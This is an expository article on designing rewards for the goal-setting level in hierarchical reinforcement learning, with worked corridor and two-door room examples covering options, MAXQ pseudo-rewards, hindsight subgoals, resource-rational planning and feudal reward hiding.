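# Designing rewards for the goal-setting level in hierarchical reinforcement learning

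## What a goal-setting agent is and how it is trained

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels that make decisions at different time scales. In the two-level version, an upper level picks a subgoal, such as "reach the stairs", and a lower level picks the individual movements that should get the agent there. Some time later, the upper level picks the next subgoal. Papers also call the two levels the manager and worker, or the high-level and low-level policies.

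Each level learns from its own reward, which the designer must choose. The lower level's reward is easier to design. It is given for approaching or reaching the current subgoal. For the upper level, the natural first choice is the reward of the task itself. But that reward may come too rarely to learn from or leave out things the designer cares about, and the upper level can earn it only through the lower level's actions. Designers therefore add to it, subtract from it or replace it, and any of these changes can produce unintended behaviour.

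In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that hierarchy is appealing because it can help with the main difficulties of learning from interaction: gathering useful experience, working out which decisions led to a good result, and reusing in one task what the agent learned in another. However, a policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour, so a hierarchy cannot improve on the best achievable performance, and a poor set of subtasks lowers it. In their example, a ready-made skill for opening doors spares an agent a lot of motor learning but fails at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Discovering a good hierarchy can also take more experience than solving the task without one, so hierarchy is most useful where the agent will reuse its subtasks many times, or where the designer already has a fair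 idea of how the task divides.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A corridor of thirteen cells, numbered 0 to 12, is enough to show the parts. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step; a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 12 gives a reward of +20 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other step gives zero reward, and the episode ends after 100 steps if the agent has not reached cell 12.

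The *state* $S_t$ is the agent's situation at step $t$, here the cell number. The agent chooses an *action* $A_t$, and the environment returns a *reward* $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. If the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

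The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards, in which a *discount* factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that walks straight down the corridor collects the reward of 20 on the twelfth step, so its return from the start is $20 \times 0.99^{11} \approx 17.9$. An agent that arrives on the hundredth step gets a return of about 7.4. Only discounting favours the short route here, because steps carry no penalty. At $\gamma = 1$, both agents would get a return of 20.

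The *action value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. An agent with correct values for the best policy needs no further planning, since it can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, probably the most widely used way of estimating those values, starts from a guess $Q$ and corrects it after every step:

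$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference each update removes. $Q$ is a table in small problems and a neural network in large ones. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises the expected return, without maximising over values.

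*Off-policy learning* means learning about one policy from experience that a different policy produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action ($\max_a$), whatever the agent actually does next. The agent can therefore explore at random and still learn the values of the best policy. In *experience replay*, which builds on off-policy learning, the agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it, so it can use one step in the world for many updates. Replay depends on old transitions still accurately describing what an action does.

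None of this helps until the agent first finds the reward. An agent that steps left and right at random needs 156 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 12, but the limit is 100, so most of its early episodes end without reward.

### One cycle of a two-level agent

An upper level now sets a new subgoal every four steps, so the decision interval $c$ is 4. The agent is in cell 0, and the upper-level policy $\mu(g \mid s)$ takes the state $s$ and outputs a subgoal $g$, such as cell 4.

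The lower level acts for the next four steps. At each step, its policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the state and the subgoal as input and chooses one primitive action, a move left or right. After each move, the lower level receives a subgoal reward. In the simplest scheme, this reward is 1 for arriving at cell 4 and 0 otherwise. Another common scheme gives minus the remaining distance, so the reward increases with each step toward the subgoal. The lower level can learn from the subgoal reward from the first episode on, long before the agent first receives the +20.

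After the fourth step the upper level takes over again, whether or not the agent has reached cell 4. If it receives the plain task reward, its pay for the interval is whatever the environment gave out during those four steps, suitably discounted:

$$R^{\text{up}}_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \gamma^3 R_{t+4}$$

Then both levels update. The lower level stores one transition for every step, each with the subgoal attached. The upper level stores a single transition for the whole interval: the cell where it began, the subgoal, the pay $R^{\text{up}}_t$ and the cell where it ended. If it learns by Q-learning, its rule has the same form as before, with subgoals in the place of actions and four steps' worth of discount:

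$$Q(S_t,g) \leftarrow Q(S_t,g) + \alpha\,[\,R^{\text{up}}_t + \gamma^4 \max_{g'} Q(S_{t+4},g') - Q(S_t,g)\,]$$

Suppose that the lower level already reaches every subgoal within range, that all upper-level values start at 0, that $\alpha = 0.5$, and that the upper level chooses cells 4, 8 and 12 in turn in each episode. In the first episode, only the last decision earns a reward, and the value of choosing cell 12 from cell 8 rises to about 9.7. In the second episode, the update reaches the previous decision, and the value of choosing cell 8 from cell 4 rises to about 4.7. In the third, the value of choosing cell 4 from cell 0 rises to about 2.2. One-step Q-learning over single moves also passes value back by one decision per episode, so it would need twelve such successful episodes to update the value of the first move from cell 0.

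Each upper-level transition spans four steps, which leaves the upper level short of training data. A full episode of 100 steps gives the lower level 100 transitions and the upper level 25.

Real systems vary the order of these operations considerably. Klissarov and colleagues reduce the many published methods to one loop of collecting experience, defining or refining what each subtask should achieve, training the subtasks, and improving the upper-level policy. Some methods run through the whole loop at every iteration. Others settle the subtasks in a separate phase beforehand, and a few have no learned upper level and use a hand-written program or a language-based planner to choose the subtask.

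### Why the upper level faces a semi-Markov problem

The standard theory assumes that each action takes one step and that the current state is enough to predict the next. For a two-level agent, the second assumption fails in the middle of an interval. An agent in cell 6 moves right if its subgoal is cell 8 and left if its subgoal is cell 4, so the cell number alone is not enough to predict its next move. When the upper level chooses a new subgoal, the assumption holds again, because the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction based on the current cell and that subgoal. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a process that is Markov at its decision points and whose decisions may last for different lengths of time.

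Two quantities describe it. The first is $p(s', \tau \mid s, o)$, the probability that a decision $o$ taken in state $s$ ends in state $s'$ after $\tau$ steps. The second is the expected pay for taking decision $o$ in state $s$ at step $t$,

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{s,o}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_{t+\tau}\,\right]$$

which is the upper level's four-step sum from the corridor with a variable length in place of four. The duration has to appear because a decision that takes ten steps delays everything after it by a factor of $\gamma^{10}$, and one that takes two steps only by $\gamma^2$. An upper level that discounted once per decision, however long the decision lasted, would treat a slow subtask as no worse than a quick one with the same result.

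Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that an ordinary Markov decision process combined with a fixed set of multi-step behaviours always yields a semi-Markov decision process. The convergence guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore carry over to the upper level, which makes a handful of decisions where a flat agent would make hundreds. This requires the agent to run each behaviour to its end before choosing again, and the set of behaviours to stay fixed. The second condition fails while the lower level is still learning, because its behaviours keep changing.

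The corridor is especially simple because every decision lasts exactly four steps unless the episode ends first, so the upper level's problem is effectively an ordinary Markov process with discount $\gamma^4$. The fixed length has a small theoretical drawback, because the end of a behaviour then depends on a step count that is not part of the state. Klissarov and colleagues mention that each behaviour could instead end with a constant probability at every step. A probability of one quarter would keep the average at four steps without needing a step count, but a quarter of all decisions would last only one step.

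### Options and goal-conditioned hierarchies

Two designs dominate the literature, and they divide the choices differently.

In the *options* framework, the upper level chooses from a set of named subtasks called options. An option is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which it may start, $\pi$ chooses the actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. A corridor agent might have the options "walk to cell 4", "walk to cell 8" and "walk to cell 12", each of which ends on arrival, however long that takes. The designer or an option-discovery algorithm has already determined which options are available. The upper level chooses only which one to run next, though many versions also let it pick a single primitive action, and $\beta$ determines when control returns to the upper level.

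The upper level receives the task reward collected while the option ran. The definition of an option does not specify what reward the option's own policy receives, or require that it receive any, because a programmer can write the policy by hand or derive it from demonstrations. A policy that does learn from reward usually receives a subgoal reward specific to its option. For example, bottleneck methods search the agent's experience for states it must pass through to reach a new region, such as doorways. For each of these states, they create an option that gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the state and ends there.

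A *goal-conditioned* hierarchy replaces the menu with a single lower-level policy that accepts any target from a goal space, often the whole set of states. The corridor agent of the previous pages works this way, with a cell number as the target. Because one network serves all the targets, practice in reaching cell 5 also helps with cell 6. The idea of rewarding the lower level for following instructions goes back to the feudal reinforcement learning of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton (1993), in which managers set subgoals for workers and reward them for reaching these. Managers also use a coarser description of the state than workers do. A worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was useless for the task, and in the strict feudal scheme it never receives the task reward.

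For reward design, the difference is that a goal-conditioned upper level can do more damage than one that chooses from a fixed set of working options, whose worst mistake is to run the wrong option. A goal-conditioned upper level can set subgoals that the lower level cannot reach in the time allowed, such as cell 12 from cell 0 in four steps. Each subgoal also determines what the lower level is rewarded for during the next interval, so a run of bad subgoals reduces the agent's task reward and trains the lower level badly.

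The border between these designs is not sharp. Klissarov and colleagues treat a goal as one of several ways to label an option, along with an index number, a point in a learned space or a phrase in ordinary language. Some older designs give the upper level even less freedom than a menu does. In a hierarchy of abstract machines, which Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell introduced in 1997, the designer writes a partial program and the agent learns only what to do at the choice points the program leaves open. For example, the program might require the agent to carry an object to a door after picking it up, but let the agent learn which object to pick up.

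### Reward engineering, and why the upper level is a special case

*Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) popularised the term "reward engineering" in AI safety. The principle is that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and autonomous, it becomes more important and more difficult to design rewards that produce the desired behaviour. A program that plays one board game can be rewarded according to the game's rules, but a system that chooses its own way through an open-ended task will meet situations its designer did not foresee, and its reward must still favour the right behaviour in them.

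Other writers use the term differently. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Reward engineering*, applies it to research that replaces an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient learned one, such as a model trained to predict human judgments when asking a person every time would cost too much. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves it for setting the weights of the terms in a reward by hand. In one experiment, an agent had to navigate to a target and stay out of lava. Across a range of penalty weights, most policies either broke the lava rule or navigated badly, and the work concludes that the approach does not scale to more complex problems. Dewey's sense is the widest of the three and includes both hand-tuned weights and learned objectives as techniques.

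Sutton and Barto's textbook rule is that a reward should tell the agent what to achieve and leave open how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how practice differs. A reward that follows the rule is often sparse, like the corridor's single +20, and practitioners tend to replace it with a denser one that they find by trial and error. The denser reward should both speed up learning and avoid unintended consequences, two aims that the doctoral dissertation *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) considers together. These aims conflict, because each added hint about how to do the task gives the agent another reward it can collect without doing the task.

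There is a formal version of the designer's problem. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* the designer has an objective $R_O$ and gives the agent a possibly different reward $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The best parameters are those under which the agent's behaviour scores highest on the designer's objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t) \,\middle|\, R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

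The expectation is taken over the behaviour that the agent's own learning method produces from $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$. A reward that works well for one learner can therefore work badly for another, even on the same task.

This dependence is strongest at the upper level of a hierarchy, because the upper level's actions are instructions. The corridor alone determines where a flat agent ends up when it moves right, but when the upper level names cell 12 from cell 8, the result also depends on the lower level that carries out the instruction. A trained lower level arrives on the fourth step, and the upper level's reward for the interval is $20 \times 0.99^3 \approx 19.4$. An untrained lower level that moves at random gets there one time in sixteen, so the expected reward is about 1.2. The task, its reward function and the upper level's decision are the same in both cases.

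On its own, a low reward for the upper level could therefore mean either that the subgoal was bad or that the lower level failed to carry out a good one. A designer who responds by changing the upper level's reward may be correcting the wrong level. The upper level's choices also affect the lower level's training, since the lower level practises only the subgoals it is given. If early failures lead the upper level to stop choosing cell 12, a lower level that learns each subgoal separately gets no further practice at the last stretch, and the subgoal that leads to the reward keeps its low value.

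## Decide what counts as a good decision at the upper level

Whether a subgoal is a good choice depends on the lower level that pursues it. A subgoal can also be the best one available even when the lower level is learning from the wrong reward. To reward good decisions at the upper level, a designer therefore needs a standard to compare them against. Researchers have proposed several, and these give different answers even on very small problems.

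### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Two of the standards come from MAXQ, in which a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each one. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates the method with a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and deliver them elsewhere on a five-by-five grid. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each action and +20 for a delivery. The top task calls the subtasks "get" and "put", which both call "navigate".

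A subtask $M_i$ has three parts, $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde{R}_i \rangle$. $T_i$ specifies the states in which the subtask ends, and $A_i$ lists the primitive actions and smaller subtasks it may use. $\tilde{R}_i$ is the *pseudo-reward*, an extra reward given when the subtask ends, based on how desirable the end state is for that subtask. In practice, Dietterich set it to 0 for end states that counted as success and to a constant such as −100 for all others.

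The pseudo-reward steers only the subtask that receives it. The task above counts the task reward that the subtask collects:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the expected task reward while subtask $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected task reward after $a$ finishes and before the calling task $i$ ends. Suppose a taxi is one move from its passenger, with seven more moves to the destination after that. Each action has a reward of $-1$, and delivery adds 20. Fetching the passenger takes one move and the pickup, so $V = -2$. The rest takes seven moves and the drop-off, so $C = 20 - 8 = 12$. The decision to fetch therefore has a value of $-2 + 12 = 10$.

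Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest cumulative reward of all policies consistent with the given hierarchy. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's own reward (task reward plus pseudo-reward), given the policies of the subtasks below it. For two levels, let $J(\mu,\pi)$ be the task reward that an upper-level policy $\mu$ and a lower-level policy $\pi$ earn together, and let $J_{\text{low}}(\pi)$ be the lower level's own return. Then

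$$\text{hierarchical:}\quad (\mu^*,\pi^*) \in \arg\max_{\mu,\pi} J(\mu,\pi)$$

$$\text{recursive:}\quad \pi_r \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{low}}(\pi), \qquad \mu_r \in \arg\max_{\mu} J(\mu,\pi_r)$$

The upper level maximises the task reward in both cases. If the recursive solution earns less reward, the cause is $\pi_r$, and changing the upper level's reward will not recover the loss unless the upper level can elicit different behaviour.

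### A room with two doors

Suppose an agent is in a room and has to reach a target outside it. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. The near door is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the target, while the far door is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the target. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the target".

With a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, the lower level gets −3 for leaving by the near door and −5 for leaving by the far door. It therefore takes the near door, and the trip takes 13 steps. This solution is recursively optimal because the lower level leaves as fast as it can and the upper level has no better option than calling "leave the room". The best policy for the same hierarchy takes the far door and needs 9 steps, but the lower level earns less of its own reward on that route.

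Dietterich's original maze has the same problem, with doorways worth −2 and −6, and he fixes it by using those values as the pseudo-rewards. In the room above, the right pseudo-rewards are −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one. The totals are then −13 for the near door and −9 for the far one, so the lower level takes the far door.

For this starting cell, any advantage of more than 2 for the far door would have worked, but that isn't true of every cell. From a cell 2 steps from the near door and 6 from the far one, the far route is shorter (10 steps against 12), but an advantage of 3 would still send the agent through the near door. From a cell 1 step from the near door and 9 from the far one, the near route is shorter (11 against 13), but an advantage of 10 would send the agent through the far door. Only the true difference of 6 gives the right choice throughout the room. So the programmer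 would have to know the value of the best solution at every exit before the agent has found that solution.

Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed in 1995 to start from guesses and correct them. If both guesses are 0, the agent uses the near door in the first round. Solving the rest of the task then gives −10 from the near door and −4 from the far door, so the agent uses the far door in the second round. Dietterich reports that the procedure provably converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but each round solves the whole hierarchical problem again, which can take as long as solving the flat problem. He suggests a version that needs less computation, which updates a pseudo-reward each time a subtask ends, using the calling task's current estimate for the end state. That version depends on exploration, because if the first guess for the far door were −20, the agent would compare −25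 for the far door with −13 for the near door and might never go to the far door to correct the guess.

A simpler repair is to let the upper level name the door. "Leave the room" becomes "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and the upper level compares

$$Q(\text{near}) = -3 - 10 = -13, \qquad Q(\text{far}) = -5 - 4 = -9$$

Each lower-level policy now has only one successful exit, so finishing quickly no longer conflicts with the task. The recursive and hierarchical solutions both take 9 steps. Dietterich allows for this by suggesting that designers define a few subtasks that differ only in their pseudo-rewards and let the agent learn which to call.

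Giving each door its own exit task means there is more to learn. In a room of 60 cells with four possible moves, one exit task has 240 action values and two have 480. The upper level, which previously had nothing to decide in the room, has to try both doors often enough to compare them. Twenty rooms with three doors each would need sixty exit tasks instead of twenty. A single goal-conditioned network can share some of this learning between doors, but the upper level still has more options to compare. The advantage of separate tasks is that the policy for the far door stays useful when the target moves, whereas pseudo-rewards of −10 and −4 are correct for only one target.

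Naming the door also works less well if moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Under the convention of 0 for success and −100 for anything else, a lower level told to use the far door would make a long detour to avoid accidentally leaving by the near one, although the remaining route from the near door is only 6 steps longer than from the far door. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012), the calling task passes down a value for every exit state, so that the subtask can take such risks into account. To keep this tractable, the paper restricts the exit values to variables that the subtask affects and the calling task's value depends on. If the agent could also leave with or without a key, for example, the exit values would need to include the key only if the target were behind a lock.

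Mistakes in defining a subtask can add far more than four steps to the agent's path. In one version of Dietterich's maze, the agent can also move west, and the second room's subtask counts either reaching the target or leaving the room as success. From most cells a door is closer than the target, so the agent steps back into the first room. The top task then calls the exit subtask again, and the agent goes back and forth forever. Counting only reaching the target as success removes the loop.

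Despite these problems, Dietterich prefers recursive optimality because it lets a subtask ignore the context in which it runs. The fastest way out of the room is the same wherever the target is, so the agent can learn it once without representing the target. A hierarchically optimal exit policy generally has to take the target into account. In a navigation task with landmarks, MAXQ learned roughly three times as fast as flat Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant parts of the state, and much more slowly than flat Q-learning when they did not. Flat Q-learning still ended with a slightly better policy, which saved about one move per trip. That saving may matter more than faster learning if the agent will perform the task a million times.

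### Today's lower level or the finished one

Both definitions describe the end of learning. During training the lower level is still clumsy, and the upper level has to choose subgoals for it anyway. If $\pi_k$ is the lower-level policy after $k$ updates and $\pi_\infty$ is the policy it will eventually settle on, there are two natural choices:

$$g_{\text{now}}(s) = \arg\max_g Q(s,g;\pi_k), \qquad g_{\text{finished}}(s) = \arg\max_g Q(s,g;\pi_\infty)$$

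The subgoal $g_{\text{now}}$ is the *best reply* to the lower level as it is. Suppose that the lower level already reaches the near door in 3 steps but takes 12 to find the far one. The whole route then takes 13 steps through the near door and 16 through the far door, so the best reply is the near door. For a finished lower level, the far door is better by four steps. The two standards agree as soon as the lower level reaches the far door in fewer than 9 steps, even if that is still well short of its best. They recommend different subgoals only where the current lower level is worse at some subgoals than at others by enough to reverse the ranking. If every walk takes twice as long as it should, the ranking stays the same, although the longer route may fail altogether if there is a time limit.

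As in the corridor, the lower level gets no practice at a subgoal that the upper level avoids, so an agent that always follows the best reply may never master the far route. Choosing the far door early loses reward for a while. If the lower level needed 100 practice episodes and lost an average of two steps in each, the agent would lose 200 steps. After mastering the route, it would save four steps per episode and recover the loss within 50 episodes. If only 20 episodes were left before training stopped, following the best reply would have been the better policy.

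Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write the upper level's reward and transition probabilities explicitly as functions of the lower-level policy. They look for a pair of policies that are each optimal given the other, which they interpret as an equilibrium of a game. The reward is easy to define under this best-reply standard, because the upper level can receive the task reward that the agent actually collected during the interval, including the penalty for every wasted step. The difficulty is that measurements go out of date when the lower-level policy changes. For example, if the lower level once took 12 steps to reach the far door, it may now take a different number.

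By contrast, *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) trains each upper level as if the policies below it were already optimal. If the upper level sets state A as the subgoal and the agent ends up in B, the method records B as the subgoal, as though the lower level had succeeded. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) makes the same substitution so that upper levels can start learning the value of subgoals before the lower levels can reach them reliably.

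This standard limits what the reward can depend on. The agent knows the path its partly trained lower level took to B, but not the path an optimal one would have taken, so penalizing each primitive step would punish the upper level for the lower level's detours, which will disappear as it trains. Levy and colleagues conclude that the upper level's reward may depend only on the state reached and the goal. Their reward is −1 if the goal has not been reached and 0 if it has.

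Such a reward counts subgoals, regardless of how many steps each one takes. If the only permitted subgoals were the two doors and the target, and each allowed up to 10 steps, both routes would take two subgoals and earn the same return of −1, although one is four steps longer. With a limit of 5 steps and intermediate cells as subgoals, the near route would need three subgoals and the far route two, so the reward would again favour the right door. A designer who uses this reward therefore has to choose the time limit carefully, because it determines the smallest difference in length that the upper level can detect.

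Assuming a competent lower level is also risky because the lower level may never become competent. A robot may be physically unable to cross the far door's threshold, which is one reason designers penalize missed subgoals. Even a "finished" lower level is optimal only for its own reward. The best upper-level policy for it is the upper half of a recursively optimal policy, so the result is still 13 steps when the exit is unspecified and the pseudo-rewards are equal.

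### Counting the cost of thinking

So far the choice of a subgoal has been free. An upper level that searches, simulates or gathers information before it chooses spends time and computation, and a standard called *resource-rationality* subtracts that expense from the reward:

$$\text{score} = R_{\text{total}} - \lambda N$$

$N$ is the number of planning operations and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. A planning operation is worth performing if it is expected to improve the decision by more than its penalty. Suppose the agent knows that the near route takes 13 steps and thinks the far route is equally likely to take 9 or 21. If it doesn't check, it should take the near route, since the far one averages 15 steps. If it checks first, it will walk 9 steps half the time and 13 the other half, an average of 11. Checking therefore saves 2 steps on average. If $\lambda$ is 3 steps, the rational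 decision is to take the near route without checking, even though there is an even chance that the far route is 4 steps shorter.

Cognitive scientists have built a model of goal-setting on this principle in order to find planning strategies that people could use. The planner sees a map whose places hide gains and losses, and pays a fee to reveal any of them before setting out. The upper level decides which candidate goals to inspect and when to stop:

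$$R^{H}(b,\text{inspect}) = -\lambda, \qquad R^{H}(b,\text{stop}) = \max_{g}\, \mathbb{E}[b(g)]$$

where $b$ is the planner's current belief about what each goal is worth. The lower level then pays the same fee to inspect places on the way to the chosen goal, and on stopping receives the expected total of the best path. This division reduces the number of operations to compare at each step from roughly the number of goals times the number of steps to their sum. A further controller can abandon a goal if its path turns out badly.

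The upper level in this model chooses goals by their value alone, ignoring the cost of reaching them. In the two-door room it would compare −10 with −4 and pick the far door from every cell, which is right from the original starting point but wrong from the cell beside the near door. Ignoring path costs is reasonable when they vary less than goal values do. The researchers tested this by shrinking the spread of goal values. When goal values varied at least as much as path costs, the hierarchical planner lost less than 5% compared with a planner without levels. When the standard deviation of goal values was about a quarter to a third of that of path costs, it lost about 10%.

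Where the assumption held, dividing the problem did not measurably lower the score. With five goals and a fee of 1 per inspection, the hierarchical planner scored 206 points after fees and the version without levels scored 204, while the best conventional search algorithm scored 157 and human participants 125. Dividing the problem also cut the time to evaluate one problem from 203 seconds to 9. The planner inspected goals until it found one that was good enough, then worked backwards from it and dropped any path on which it met a large loss. In a training experiment with 168 participants, those who watched demonstrations of this strategy scored 204 points per trial, while those who only practised scored 177.

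A second test deliberately violated the assumption. Every route to a goal passed a place with a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,500 points. A hierarchical planner that could not change its goal averaged −80 points, about the same as the human participants. One that could change its goal averaged 51 points, because it checked the risky place first and switched goals if it found the loss. This result is a reason not to reward the upper level only for the value of the goal it picks, unless it can reconsider that goal when the lower level finds a problem.

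This standard requires a penalty for thinking, in the same units as the task reward. The penalty was part of the rules in these experiments, but in most applications the designer has to invent it. A penalty that is too high will make the agent choose hastily, and one that is too low will let it deliberate past the point where the answer is useful. If the upper level simply looks up learned values, the penalty hardly varies between decisions, so it doesn't affect which subgoal is best.

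### Why an agent without levels may still do better

If the wall of the room also had a gap 4 steps from the start and 3 from the target, a flat agent could learn the seven-step route through it. An upper level that can only set the two doors as goals would not find that route, however good its reward, because a hierarchically optimal policy is only the best of those the hierarchy permits. A MAXQ hierarchy rules out policies by limiting each subtask to a list of actions and by running it, once called, until it reaches one of its end states. A recursively optimal policy can do worse still, as can a best response to a lower level that is still learning, and a resource-rational policy deliberately accepts some loss to save computation.

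If the upper level can also choose every primitive action directly, however, it can represent the best flat policy, and Sutton and colleagues proved that learning with fixed options then converges to that policy. Dietterich notes that in this case it is hard to say anything formal about how much the options help, and that they may even slow learning.

Commitment to a subgoal is a separate source of loss. If a slip leaves the agent right beside the near door on its way to the far one, it might do better to change its plan, but an upper level that has to wait for the subtask to end cannot. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss in a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step. They vary both how the agent trains and how it acts afterwards:

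| Upper-level policy optimised for | Acts by finishing each subtask | Acts by choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

A subgoal that is excellent for the next two steps may be a poor one to pursue to the end, so the policy that is best when the agent can reconsider may be worse than another when it cannot. The designer therefore has to know when the upper level will next choose a subgoal before judging whether its decisions are good.

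How much switching between options helps varies widely between tasks. In a four-room grid where a third of the moves could go astray, agents with four options took 49 steps on average when they finished each option and 42 when the same policies could switch at every step. Agents trained for switching took 17, though results for the first two groups varied greatly between runs. Switching raised the success rate of a method by Levy and colleagues from 49% to 72% on one simulated robot task, but by only two or three percentage points on three others. On a simulated running task with two options, training for switching made no discernible difference.

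Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy with fixed lower-level policies, choosing a subtask again at every step is at least as good as finishing each one, provided the upper-level policy is optimal for the way it was trained. With more levels, the guarantee needs a further condition on which subtasks each level may call, and they give a counterexample in which letting a higher level choose again lowers the reward. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned less well, because finishing a subtask takes an agent to places it would seldom reach by choosing each move independently. Their one-stage method therefore has the agent finish each subtask while gathering experience, updates the upper-level values as if the agent could choose again at every step, and lets it do so only after training.

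## Divide the reward between the upper and the lower level

In the two-door room, the agent walked four steps too far even though the upper level had the right reward, because the lower level got more reward by leaving through the nearer door. A designer therefore has to choose the two rewards together, and the main decision is how much of the task reward, if any, to give the lower level.

### Hide the task reward from the lower level

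In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton gave the lower level none of the task reward. Under their rule, called *reward hiding*, the lower level is rewarded for reaching its subgoal, even if that subgoal was useless. If it misses the subgoal, it gets nothing, even if its actions happened to achieve the upper level's goal.

Dividing the reward helps early in training, when most subgoals are poor and the agent may never have found the task reward. A lower level that depended on that reward would then have nothing to learn from.

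A companion rule, *information hiding*, limits the information each level receives. A manager sees the state more coarsely than the level below, and it observes whether that level carried out the command and at what cost, but not how. The level below doesn't observe the command its manager is following. These limits keep the learning problems small. In the 13-cell corridor, a lower level with three possible subgoals and two moves has 13 × 3 × 2 = 78 action values to learn. It would have 1,014 if it also had to account for a final target that could be in any cell.

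Dayan and Hinton tried the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters and so on, with a manager for every block. A manager could order a move to the neighbouring block in one of four directions or a search for the goal inside the current block. Each level learned from the length of the path at its own scale, and only when all the levels below had carried out their orders.

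The feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many of its moves did not carry out any higher-level command and it had to learn which commands were impossible. Later it became much faster. When the goal moved, the agent was again slow to stop searching the old location, but then found the new one quickly because it still knew how to get around. In larger mazes the advantage appeared after fewer iterations. Dayan and Hinton did little tuning of either method, so the curves are more useful as an illustration of the idea than as a measure of its benefit.

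Hiding the manager's reward and task from the lower level has drawbacks. The lower level has to learn to carry out every command the manager might give, including useless ones, so Dayan and Hinton expected the design to help mainly when tasks change. The lower level may also miss shortcuts that it could take if it knew the manager's task. But if every level knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original.

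An alternative to hiding reward from the lower level already existed in 1992, when, according to Dayan and Hinton, Jameson balanced a pole with two different two-level agents. In one, the lower level's reward depended on how closely it followed the upper level's commands. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the world, and the lower level also had to make its predictions of future reward depend on the upper level's output. Both agents kept the pole up for long periods.

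### The standard split

Most goal-conditioned methods now use some version of the feudal division. A typical form comes from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called HIRO:

$$R^{\text{up}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{c} R_{t+i}, \qquad r^{\text{low}}_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Both rewards are the same as in the corridor example, except that the upper level's sum has no discount inside the interval. Here $g_t$ is a desired change of state, such as "+4 cells". After the agent moves from cell 0 to cell 1, the method changes the subgoal to "+3 cells", so the target stays at cell 4.

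If an agent in a corridor walks straight from cell 0 to cell 4, its lower level receives rewards of −3, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −6. If it pushes against the wall at cell 0 for four steps instead, the lower level receives a total of −16. The upper level receives 0 in both cases, because the task reward is eight cells beyond cell 4. The lower level can therefore learn to walk before the upper level has learned where to send it.

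Nachum and colleagues consider this early feedback essential for robots. They also tried an options method whose lower-level policies learn from the task reward alone, but no version they tried performed reasonably on a simulated four-legged robot. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of learning to walk from the task reward. That is plausible, but the methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

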